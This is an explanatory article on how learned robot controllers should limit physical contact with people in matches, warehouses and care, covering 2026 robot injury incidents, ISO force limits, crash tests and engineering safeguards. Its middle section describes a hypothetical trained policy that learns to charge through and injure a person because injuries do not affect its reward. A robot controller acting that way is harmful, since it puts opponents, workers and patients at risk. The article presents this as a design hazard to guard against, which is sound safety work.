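# How learned robot controllers should handle physical contact with people in competitive settings

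## Learned controllers and the settings in which robots compete with people

A learned robot controller is software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers train it instead of writing every rule by hand. These controllers let two-legged robots run, kick and get up after a fall. Some of these robots work close to people whose aims conflict with the robot's task, such as an opponent in a match, a warehouse worker who needs the same aisle, or a patient who would rather stay lying down. Research on contact in these settings is about how a robot can pursue its task without injuring the person in its way.

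Two events in 2026 gave many people some idea of the physical harm humanoid robots can do to people, though neither involved a learned controller choosing to hurt anyone.

### A cage fight and a kick

On 18 September, Frankie LaPenna, an influencer known for stunt videos, fought three humanoids one after another in an octagonal cage in San Francisco, at an event organised by Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK), a start-up that stages robot fights. LaPenna, who is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 205 pounds, wore a helmet, padding and spiked gloves, according to the Los Angeles Times report that Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026) quotes. He dominated the first robot, which was billed as "the child robot". The second resembled the Terminator. The fight video listed it at 6 feet and 200 pounds, with a kick force of 850 pounds (about 3,800 newtons), which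 is a promoter's figure. One of its kicks knocked LaPenna across the mat, but another made the robot fall, and its head came off. LaPenna won that bout and led early in the third, then tired and asked to stop, saying afterwards that the last robot "doesn't get tired".

TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) describes one robot kicking LaPenna in the face and sending him into the side of the cage, and another landing a fast series of punches to his face. International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* (2026) reports a less serious injury than those blows suggest, a hand hurt on a metal frame. Although the three fights were split two to one, Ken Goldberg, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that it was "very unfair" to match a person with a heavily motorised machine,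 and pointed to steel bodies that can weigh several hundred pounds.

A human operator chose the blows through a remote virtual-reality system. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* describes REK's design, in which the pilot wears a headset and arm controllers, sees a cockpit view from the robot, and throws punches that the robot copies in the cage. ABC7 News' *Futuristic Fight Club* (2025) covered a bout REK held a year earlier, in which two professional fighters used headsets to pilot two robots. In the later fight, the pilot decided to kick and chose whom to kick, but an onboard controller still has to turn a pilot's gestures into joint commands and keep the robot balanced. In current humanoids, that controller is often trained.

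The California State Athletic Commission responded by sending REK a cease-and-desist letter, quoted in Barmann (2026), *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness*. The commission ordered REK to stop holding or promoting any boxing or mixed martial arts event "involving any human" in the state without its prior approval. Taking part in or promoting such a contest without a licence is a misdemeanour. The letter probably dates from 23 September, as the Los Angeles Times reports. TechSpot gives 30 September, but that is when REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, posted it online. REK argues that California law does not cover fights against robots. The commission's case depends on the presence of a human in an unlicensed contest, so it would be the same whether a pilot or a trained controller threw the punches.

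The other event took place on 1 June, during Children's Day celebrations at the botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-west China. A humanoid in a blue clown wig was performing martial-arts moves close to a crowd of children when its spinning kick struck a boy in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but had no serious injury, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). NDTV and others identify the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the model only as "likely" a G1 and the exact cause of the kick as not established.

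Accounts differ on who or what controlled the robot. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, writes that it was running a pre-programmed routine inspired by kung fu and that the boy was within its reach at the wrong moment. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Both accounts could be true, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control. A trained controller may well have kept the robot upright through the spin, but neither account involves a controller balancing the child's safety against a goal.

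The G1, a small humanoid, weighs roughly 70 pounds, and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, as Futurism notes. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts its kicking force at about 100 newtons, but this figure looks like a confusion with the torque. Torque is the turning effect at a joint. The force of a blow also depends on the foot's speed, the mass behind it and the part of the body it hits, so it can be far higher than 100 newtons.

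Similar accidents had happened before. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten group was watching a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, when the robot, controlled by a staff member, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl, who had not moved, on the upper lip. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a news report based on interviews with her mother and the museum. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. A magazine investigation, 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), confirmed with the contractor that this robot too was made by Unitree. It also describes a humanoid in Chengdu that left its preset path in February 2026 and knocked down an elderly spectator. None of these shows had a physical barrier. In March, a dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping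 mall failed to detect a child, struck the child in the face and continued its routine, according to the OECD's summary, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

In another case, it is harder to tell whether a person caused the robot's movement. Futurism reports that earlier in 2026 a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell, and thrashed its limbs on the ground, hitting a man on the nose. People don't choreograph thrashing, so the movement may have come from the robot's own balance controller responding to the fall. The report doesn't establish the cause, which only the robot's records could show. The family in Xiangyang asked for the robot's running logs and the operator's training records, but none of the parties produced them. In Hong Kong, a lawmaker asked in June whether the government would require developers to keep records of how their algorithms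 reach decisions.

### From a score to a way of moving

Unlike a stored dance routine, which continues regardless of who is in the way, a learned controller can respond to the person in front of it, and its response depends on its training. A simple game can illustrate how that training works. A robot stands in a corridor three metres wide, with a line on the floor five metres ahead and a person standing in between. The robot wins the round if it crosses the line within ten seconds. Otherwise, the person wins.

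The robot's policy is the trained function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement command. At each step *t*, the robot reads its joint angles, the tilt of its trunk, and the person's position and speed, together written *s*ₜ. Given these readings, the policy, written π, assigns a probability to each command *a*ₜ that the robot could send to its motors. In most current work, π is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values. If it issues fifty commands a second, a full ten-second round takes 500 commands. A run to the left is the combined result of these small commands, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to "run round the left side".

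The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens. In the corridor they might give +1 when the robot crosses the line, −1 when time runs out, and 0 at every other step. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In symbols, it looks for the policy that maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, E is the average over many rounds, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. This expression is the whole of what training tries to increase. If a consequence of the robot's movement changes none of the *r*ₜ, now or later, it has no effect on *J*.

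At the start of training, the commands are close to random and the robot mostly falls over. The algorithm compares the reward that followed each command with the policy's usual reward from a similar position, then adjusts the network to make commands that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this over millions of rounds. A robot that cannot yet walk will almost never reach the line, so designers usually add small rewards for staying upright and moving forward, which let the policy improve before its first win.

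Most training takes place in simulation because a physical robot would not survive a million falls and nobody should stand in front of one while it learns. A program computes how bodies with given masses, joints and friction move and collide, and it runs thousands of trials at once, faster than real time. Designers vary the masses, friction and sensor delays between trials so that the policy still works on a real robot that doesn't exactly match any simulated one. The simulated person is often a set of rigid links connected by joints. When the robot hits these links, the program computes the forces and how the links move, but it doesn't compute injuries such as bruises or a broken wrist unless someone has modeled them.

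The simulated person also needs a behavior. A designer can script it to stand still or step from side to side, but the policy soon learns to beat the script and then has nothing more to learn from it. Self-play avoids this by training a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the corridor, one network can play both parts, with an extra input that marks whether it is the runner or the blocker. If the runner learns to dash left, the blocker learns to cover the left, and the runner then does better with a feint. Each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other, so both can improve without any human demonstration. But the copy is at best a model of a robot opponent, and it differs from a person in ways that matter for contact. It doesn't tire or flinch, and if a shove topples it, it loses only a point and starts the next round back on its feet.

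The corridor game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other side's loss. If *u*ᴿ is the robot's score and *u*ᴾ the person's, then *u*ᴿ + *u*ᴾ = 0 in every round. A cautious player chooses the policy with the best average score against the opponent most damaging to that policy. No result is better than another for both sides, so neither side can improve its score by being considerate of the other.

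However, only the scoring is zero-sum. When a real robot plays a real person, both the player and the robot's owner would prefer a round that ends without a broken wrist, whoever wins. The score does not account for this shared interest in avoiding injury.

### Opponents, co-workers and patients

In games, competition has its ordinary sense, in which the rules set one side against the other. The sports differ a good deal in how much contact they involve. According to 서울신문's *베이징 달군 AI로봇 킥복싱* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, 2,056 robots from 16 countries took part in 51 events at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. One of those events was kickboxing, where the aim is to land blows. In football, players collide while going for the ball, and in table tennis a table separates them. If a human replaces one of the robots, the scoring can stay the same, but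 the consequences of a hit change completely. A human player has at least agreed to some contact. LaPenna had, unlike the boy in Urumqi, and he could call off the bout when he had had enough.

In a warehouse, people and robots compete for space and time without being opponents. For example, a robot carrying a bin and a worker with a trolley may reach opposite ends of an aisle that has room for only one of them. If the designers reward the robot for each delivery and subtract a little for every second it takes, waiting reduces its reward, while driving on does not if the worker steps back. Since people usually step back from a moving machine, training can favour a policy that edges forward and relies on them to yield. It can also favour one that stops at the entrance to the aisle to keep its place. This is not a zero-sum game, because the worker may lose half a minute so that the robot can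 save five seconds, and the warehouse as a whole would do better if the robot waited. A reward that counts only the robot's own deliveries leaves out the worker's lost time.

In care, the conflict is between the robot's task and the patient's wishes. A robot may be washing a patient's arm or pulling a sleeve over it when the patient pulls away because the grip hurts, the water is cold, or they want to be left alone. If a policy's reward depends on finishing the wash, the patient's resistance has the same role as the blocker in the corridor, and the policy is rewarded for overcoming it. The patient is in a worse position than a player because the robot cannot do its job from a distance, and a frail person may be unable to get away or to push back hard enough for anyone to notice. A policy that treats resistance as an obstacle also ignores what is often the best available evidence of what the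 patient wants.

### A strategy that wins and injures

The same difficulty arises in all of these settings, and can be illustrated with invented numbers for the corridor. Suppose the robot crosses the line in 55 rounds out of 100 when it runs around the person, and in 80 out of 100 when it lowers a shoulder and runs straight through them. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and ignoring the discount, the first approach earns an average of 0.10 per round and the second 0.60. Suppose also that running through the person injures them in 5 rounds out of 100. The injuries don't affect either average, so training will move the policy towards charging, and would do so even if the person were injured in 50 rounds out of 100. If an injured person blocked less well for the rest of the match, the injuries would even raise the robot's score.

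A robot can learn to charge at people without hostility or any concept of injury. Early in training, the robot stumbles into the simulated person, the person falls, and the robot happens to cross the line. The algorithm makes the commands that led there slightly more probable, and after enough repetitions the stumble becomes a charge. This can happen even if the designers don't reward contact, though some scoring rules do. Contact only has to help the robot cross the line, with no penalty in the reward and no separate limit on the robot's movement to discourage it. Training a policy only on the score therefore does not discourage a winning strategy that injures people.

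## How much force a human body can take

To keep a robot from charging at people, its designers have to decide how hard it may make contact with them. Most engineers take their figures from the safety standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218-2:2025, the second part of *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers industrial robot installations. It includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with workers. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these rules, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) found that Annex M of the new standard kept the earlier contact limits unchanged.

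The annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means it is guidance and not a requirement. But the EU listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety software firm IBF Solutions. A manufacturer who follows it can now presume that a machine meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers.

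### Limits set near the onset of pain

The limits apply to what ISO calls power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch people as long as it does not press or strike too hard. Some limits are on force, in newtons, and others are on pressure, which is force divided by the contact area. Contact with something sharp, such as the corner of a gripper, usually reaches the pressure limit first, while contact with something broad, such as a padded arm, usually reaches the force limit first.

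ISO also distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot strikes or pushes a body part that is free to recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part or keeps pressing on it and the person cannot get away. Contact that lasts longer than half a second counts as quasi-static. For the chest, the quasi-static limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load, and the transient limit is 280 newtons. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) shows how engineers apply such a pair of limits to a single collision: the force may reach 280 newtons during the first half second and must stay below 140 after that.

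The face has the lowest force limit of any region, 65 newtons, and the skull and forehead have a limit of 130 newtons. ISO doubles the quasi-static limit for brief contact with every other region but not with these two, as Zanella and colleagues note, so a quick blow to the face has the same limit as a slow push.

Much of the evidence behind these numbers comes from one experiment, described in *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). After searching the literature for injury data, DGUV researchers worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds. The Mainz team slowly pressed a small angular plunger against 100 healthy adults, at 29 places on the body, to find the point at which the feeling of pressure turned into pain.

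ISO concluded from this that an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain and that even slight injuries are unacceptable, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. ISO's numerical limits are a little less strict. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* notes that ISO/TS 15066 treats the third quartile of the measurements as the representative value. Three quarters of the participants had a threshold at or below that value, so most of them would already feel some pain at the limit. In the study's own measurements, pain began below ISO's values and became unbearable only above them. Very few participants had even minor bruising at that maximum. A contact at the limit therefore probably hurts a healthy adult a little and leaves no mark.

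The doubling for brief contact has weaker support, because the Mainz plunger moved slowly and the experiment included no blows. DGUV has since worked with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation on impact tests, including pendulum strikes to the forearm, so the estimated factor can be checked against measured values. The researchers have sent their results to the standards committees for the next revision.

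### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can measure the force of a blow only after the blow has begun. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit that applies before contact, using a model with two bodies and a spring. One body is the robot, with effective mass *m*ᴿ, the moving part's apparent mass at the point of impact. The other is the struck part of the person, with effective mass *m*ᴴ. The spring, of stiffness *k*, represents the flesh between them.

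Suppose the robot arrives at speed *v* and the person is standing still. The flesh compresses, which slows the robot and speeds up the body part, until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is *m*ᴿ*v* / (*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ). At this moment the compression and the force are at their greatest. The two bodies together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference is

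½*mv*², where *m* = 1/(1/*m*ᴴ + 1/*m*ᴿ).

The quantity *m* is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the peak force and, from it, the highest permissible speed:

*F* = *v*√(*mk*), so *v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ/√(*mk*).

If the person is moving too, *v* is the closing speed between them.

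*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's values for the human body. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, the reduced mass is 1/(1/40 + 1/10) = 8 kilograms, and √(8 × 25,000) is about 447. With the transient limit of 280 newtons, the highest permissible speed is 280/447, or about 0.63 metres per second.

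If the robot and the person walk towards each other at 1.2 metres per second each, they close at 2.4 metres per second, and the peak force is 2.4 × 447, or about 1,070 newtons, nearly four times the limit. The energy in the flesh grows with the square of the speed, from about 1.6 joules at the force limit to about 23 joules in this collision.

The blow is also very short. In this model the force peaks after (π/2)√(*m*/*k*) seconds, here about 28 milliseconds. A policy that issues fifty commands a second would send only one or two in that time. That is too few to detect a collision and soften it, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone.

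The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body. The table uses the values in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi and the same 10-kilogram robot, with the force limit doubled for brief contact everywhere except the head.

| Body region | Force limit, brief contact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) | Peak force at 2.4 m/s (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
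| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 1,150 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 | 1,620 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 1,070 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 | 680 |
| Hands and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 490 |
| Lower legs | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.36 | 1,750 |

A hand can tolerate a hit from a faster robot than a chest can, because the hand is light and moves back when struck. A standing person's lower leg has a large effective mass because it bears the person's weight and cannot swing back freely.

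For a robot in a game, the row for the face matters most, because a robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume the worst. Zanella and colleagues calculated safe speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. When the controller knew that the arm could hit only the chest, and that the chest was free to recoil, the arm could move at about 1.5 metres per second on average. When the controller had to allow for a blow to the face, possible clamping and ISO's rough estimate of the arm's mass, the limit fell to 0.10 metres per second. An opponent who ducks, dives and turns puts a robot close to that worst case, where it would be too slow to win a ball game.

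### What the model leaves out

The robot's effective mass is uncertain. ISO's rule of thumb estimates it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it carries. A more exact formula accounts for the robot's posture and the direction of the blow, since an arm has more effective mass when it strikes along its length than when it can fold. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule of thumb was usually too cautious, but in some postures it underestimated the effective mass and so permitted too high a speed.

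The model also treats the collision as motion along a single line, with one point of contact and a spring that never stiffens. It ignores energy lost as heat, any padding on the robot, which would lower the real force, and any push from the motors during the blow, which would raise it. The perfect spring is a fair approximation near the pain limit, where the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres. At 2.4 metres per second the formula predicts 43 millimetres of compression, and ribs can't be expected to behave like a spring over that distance. The figure of 1,070 newtons is therefore not a precise forecast, but it does show that the blow is far beyond the limit.

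ISO's formula has a more serious weakness when a body part is clamped. A hand against a wall cannot recoil, so in the equations its mass is effectively infinite and the reduced mass equals the robot's own. ISO halves the force limit for quasi-static contact but keeps the hand's free mass of 0.6 kilograms in the formula. For the 10-kilogram robot, that gives a permissible speed of 0.68 metres per second. At that speed, the peak force on a hand against a wall is about 590 newtons, more than four times the 140-newton limit. The safe speed for the clamped hand is 0.16 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk in such cases, and found the largest gaps for the neck, the arms and the hands.

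The formula does not cover two other hazards. The first is prolonged contact, such as when a robot supports or guides a person, where strain can build up without any collision. The second is falling. A steady push of 140 newtons on the chest is within the limit, but it equals about a fifth of a 70-kilogram person's weight and may knock over someone who is off balance.

### World Cup fouls and crash tests

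In 2007, long before humanoids could play a real match, Haddadin, Laue and colleagues asked in *Foul 2050* what would happen if one team in a football match consisted of robots. The title refers to RoboCup, a robot football competition whose goal is to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. The paper is mostly argument. The researchers picked out 29 scenes of physical contact from two matches of the 2006 World Cup, the final and a notoriously rough game between Portugal and the Netherlands. They sorted these into trips, collisions of trunk and head, blows from limbs, and pushing, and considered in each case whether a robot would do more harm than a human player.

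Their standard was that a match against robots should be no more dangerous than an ordinary one. They did not ask for a harmless robot, because they presumed that such a robot could never win. From this standard they concluded that a robot should weigh about as much as a professional player, around 76 kilograms, since a much heavier one could crush a person it fell on. They also called for padding, above all on the elbows, and springy joints that separate the mass of the motors from the limb that strikes. Before the robot kicks, it must establish with complete reliability that no human head is in the way.

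By the paper's calculations, a robot leg with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has to swing its foot at 12 to 20 metres per second to send the ball off at the speed of a human shot, which is 16 to 27 metres per second. But by the two-body formula, the same foot would have to stay below 0.93 metres per second to keep within ISO's limit for the chest. The robots of the day were far too slow for a real shot. When the team had a large industrial robot kick a ball at the robot's top speed, 3.7 metres per second, the ball landed about two metres away.

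Haddadin and colleagues also simulated a ball hitting a player's head and rated the impact with the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash testing that combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration. Shots at human speed posed no serious threat, but shots 50% faster were much more dangerous, so a robot team could not safely make up for poor play by shooting harder.

Drawing on earlier crash tests, Haddadin and colleagues wrote that a robot of any mass, moving at not much more than 2 metres per second, could not become dangerous to a person who was free to recoil. By "dangerous" they meant the severe injuries that the car industry measures, and they did not rule out fractures or cuts. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a later experimental study that found the car industry's measure, the Head Injury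 Criterion, poorly suited to robots and proposed using contact force instead, as a sign of likely fractures.

Tests representing a wider range of people have since narrowed the claim. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into crash-test dummies at a Swiss vehicle-testing centre. The robot weighed 60 kilograms, or 133 with a dummy passenger. One pedestrian dummy represented a 15-kilogram child aged three to five, and the other an average adult man. The impact speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and about 3.1 metres per second, the highest being the speed at which a walking person and a slow robot collide head on.

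At 3.1 metres per second, the heavier robot gave the child a 14% probability of serious head injury and a 51% probability of serious chest injury, with a peak force on the chest of about 1,270 newtons. At 1.5 metres per second and below, the researchers found no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. The robot hit the adult on the lower leg. The estimated risk of a broken shin was 8% at the lowest speed, 15% at the middle speed and 33% at the highest, so a robot moving at well under 2 metres per second can plausibly break an adult's leg.

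The fall afterwards was often worse than the collision. The head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not in 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy, and in 1 of the 3 trials in which the adult dummy fell. The robot's speed made little difference. Dummies cannot put out a hand or take a step, so they probably fall more often and more heavily than a healthy adult would, though a small child or a frail person may do little better.

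The same study extended these results with a computer model. Above about 20 kilograms, extra robot mass hardly changed the injury to a child's head, as the two-body formula predicts, because the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the head. Replacing hard plastic with soft rubber had a far larger effect, cutting the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%. In the model, the threshold for concussion in children under 18 kilograms was 0.15 metres per second, far below the speeds at which the dummy's readings looked harmless. The Head Injury Criterion tracks serious injury such as skull fracture, so a low score does not rule out a concussion.

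There were few trials, and the adult dummy never took a blow to the chest or head, where a humanoid's shoulder or fist would land. The results still show a wide gap between limits based on pain and limits based on injury. For the face of a healthy adult, the pain-based limit is about 0.14 metres per second, while the child dummy's head showed no sign of serious injury at ten times that speed. Any proposal to let players accept harder contact would set a limit within that gap.

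### Who the standards cover

ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are "working adults". It explicitly excludes healthcare, consumer products, service robots and any use to which the public has access. It covers warehouses, but not the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a moving platform, as on many warehouse robots. A professional footballer is a working adult, but a pitch is not an industrial workplace. Patients and children in a crowd are also outside its scope. The earlier specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), had the same boundary, but added that its principles could be useful in other areas of robotics and that its limit values would probably change.

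Several documents that may fill the gaps are in preparation. One is ISO 15066-1, the successor to the 2016 specification, which will cover biomechanical thresholds and the data behind them. Work on it began on 23 June 2025, according to the project entry for ISO's *Collaborative Safety*. The standard's title refers to contact with robots "or moving machine parts", and the new impact data would fit naturally in it.

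The current standard for robots that serve people outside industry is ISO 13482, from 2014. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It accounts for physical contact and covers personal and commercial service robots, but not medical ones. Of all these documents, it is the closest match for a robot that plays with members of the public.

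A humanoid robot can also fall on someone when its power fails, because it has to balance actively. ISO 25785-1 is meant for robots that balance this way, but in June 2026 it was still at the committee stage, where national bodies comment on a draft. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to industrial sites and excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A fighting robot like REK's would be outside its scope because it isn't industrial, and probably also because it is driven remotely.

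### Consent to harder contact

For now, organisers of matches between people and robots have to choose a force limit without a standard written for the purpose. The first argument against borrowing the industrial values, the obvious choice, is that people already exceed them when they collide with one another. In the two-body model, two adults, each with a 40-kilogram chest of ISO's stiffness, produce a peak force of about 1,200 newtons when they walk into each other at a closing speed of 2.4 metres per second. That is more than the 10-kilogram robot produces at that speed and over four times the limit. A robot forbidden such collisions could not play ordinary football, whose laws describe contact between players as normal and acceptable.

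The industrial limits were also written for a different kind of contact, as DGUV's original recommendations covered accidental collisions at work and excluded contact that a person seeks out. Unlike workers, who have no reason to accept pain from a machine, players accept some for the sake of the game. The forces that caused volunteers the most pain they could bear were above ISO's limits and left hardly any bruises, so it seems an adult could agree to more force than those limits allow without being injured.

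The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults in general, so even if athletes accept more pain, the data don't show how much more. There is also no reliable way to predict injury from pain. Zanella and colleagues explain that injury thresholds come mainly from dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which show when a bone breaks but not when a living person first suffers minor damage. A player who agrees to twice the industrial limit knows roughly how much it will hurt, but neither the player nor the organiser knows how much it raises the chance of injury.

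People's tolerance for force also varies more than a single limit reflects. Paez-Granados and Billard cite fracture data in which women under 40 are 1.68 times as likely to break a shin as men of the same age, and the risk is higher still for people over 70. The size of the risk for older people is unclear. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports very wide margins of error in impact studies that used the bodies of older adults. Children cannot give the consent that a competitor gives, and a patient who needs washing has not given it.

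A human player who charges into someone gets hurt too, and that restrains most players. A robot policy trained only to win has no such restraint. If its designers raise the force limit, training will tend to produce a policy that reaches the new limit in every round, whereas a human opponent would reach it occasionally, by accident. A player can leave the game, as LaPenna did, but nobody can withdraw consent in the 28 milliseconds between the first touch and the peak force.

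Consistent with this evidence, Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* holds that wanted contact and collisions should be assessed separately, but that the load on the body has to stay within a safe level in both. This supports a higher limit for brief blows to the trunk and limbs of healthy adult players, once impact tests on volunteers have shown the load at which minor injury begins. It does not support a higher limit for the head, where a mistake would do the most harm, or for a player pinned against a wall or the ground, who cannot get away.

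A player's consent to greater force would also allow only a modest increase in speed, because peak force rises in proportion to speed. A player who accepted 560 newtons, double the chest limit, would allow the 10-kilogram robot to close at 1.25 metres per second, still only walking pace. To allow 2.4 metres per second by consent alone, the player would have to accept nearly four times the limit. Making the striking part lighter or softer also raises the permissible speed, without requiring the player to accept more pain.

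## Physical limits beneath the learned policy

A force limit protects people only if something in the robot enforces it. The policy cannot do this alone, because a neural network can issue a bad command at any time, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. Engineers therefore add limits beneath the policy that apply to every command. Some are built into the robot's body, and others are in simpler software between the policy and the motors.

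Most engineering measures protect people much better against one kind of contact, transient or quasi-static, than against the other. A robot in a contact sport mainly needs measures that limit the initial impact, while a robot that holds a patient's arm mainly needs measures that limit sustained force.

### Lighter limbs and capped motors

A light, padded limb does less harm even when the software fails or the power is off. In the two-body collision model, halving the robot's effective mass from 10 to 5 kilograms raises the highest permissible speed for contact with the chest from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second. Padding acts as a second spring in series with the flesh. A pad as stiff as the chest would let the 10-kilogram robot move at 0.89 metres per second, if the pad can compress by 11 millimetres. Together, the two changes allow about 1.2 metres per second, which is walking pace, but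 a robot and a person who walk into each other close at twice that speed.

Engineers can also cap the torque of each joint. The force a joint exerts on a person is its torque divided by the distance from the joint to the point of contact. The G1's strongest joint can produce 100 newton metres, so it can push with 200 newtons at half a metre, which is more than the 140 newtons that ISO allows for sustained pressure on the chest. A cap of 70 newton metres would bring the push down to that limit. But at 20 centimetres the same torque produces 350 newtons, so the cap has to be low enough for the worst posture or change with posture.

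A robot needs a speed cap as well as a torque cap, because even a weak motor can make a limb move fast if it pushes for long enough. Designers can build the speed cap into the commands that the policy is able to send. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020) describes a way to do this for robot arms. At each step, the software calculates the range of accelerations that will keep each joint within its limits on position, speed and acceleration, both now and later. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, where −1 selects the bottom of that range and 1 selects the top, so even an untrained network that produces random numbers can't break the limits. A penalty for speeding has no effect until the network has learned from it, and even then doesn't guarantee that the network will stay within the limit.

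Torque is harder to cap this way because the load on one joint depends on how the others are moving. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) simulated each movement just before the robot carried it out and replaced any that would break a limit. They tested a simulated industrial arm after lowering its torque limits by 40%. The trained policy exceeded the limits in 52% of trials without the check and in none with it. The check reduced the number of target points reached per trial from 8.9 to 8.2 for a single arm, and from 8.4 to 6.2 when two arms shared a workspace.

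### Impedance control

An ordinary industrial arm goes to its commanded position and pushes as hard as its motors allow if something is in the way. Impedance control instead makes the robot respond to a push like a spring and damper of chosen stiffness. The controller computes a force

F = K(x_target − x) − D × velocity

where x is the hand's actual position, x_target is the position it should reach, K is the stiffness and D is the damping, which slows the movement and prevents the hand from bouncing around its target. Suppose that K is 500 newtons per metre and a person's body holds the hand 10 centimetres short of its target. Once the hand has stopped, the damping term is zero and the robot pushes steadily with 500 × 0.1 = 50 newtons. This is below ISO's sustained limits for the chest and the face. At 1,000 newtons per metre the push would be 100 newtons, too much for the face, and at 40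 it would be only 4.

The same softness has little effect on the force of the first impact. When the 10-kilogram arm hits a chest at 0.63 metres per second, the force peaks at 280 newtons after about 28 milliseconds. If the arm was on its target at contact, it can be at most 2 centimetres from the target when the force peaks, so a spring of 500 newtons per metre changes the force by less than 10 newtons. The flesh of the chest, which is fifty times as stiff as that spring, stops the arm. Damping has a somewhat larger effect. If the target stops dead at the moment of contact, a damper strong enough to prevent the arm from overshooting lowers the peak by about 15%. The rest of the peak force depends on the arm's mass and its speed at contact.

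A soft spring also doesn't limit sustained force if the policy can move the target. If the target is 30 centimetres behind the surface of the person's chest, the 500-newton-per-metre spring pushes with 150 newtons, which is over the limit. In most learned humanoid controllers, the policy can move the target. It sends each joint a target angle, usually fifty times a second, and a spring-like motor controller pulls the joint towards that angle. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMimic*, warn that making these joint springs softer doesn't necessarily make the robot soft. The policy can compensate by setting targets further away, and whether it does depends mainly on its rewards and training data. To keep force under the limit for every command, impedance control needs a cap on the force itself or on the distance between the hand and its target.

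The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an energy tank, which caps the energy a robot can put into a contact. The software tracks this energy and restricts the motors when the allowance runs out. This prevents a push from growing out of control when sensors lag or the controller's stiffness is set too high.

### Collision reflexes

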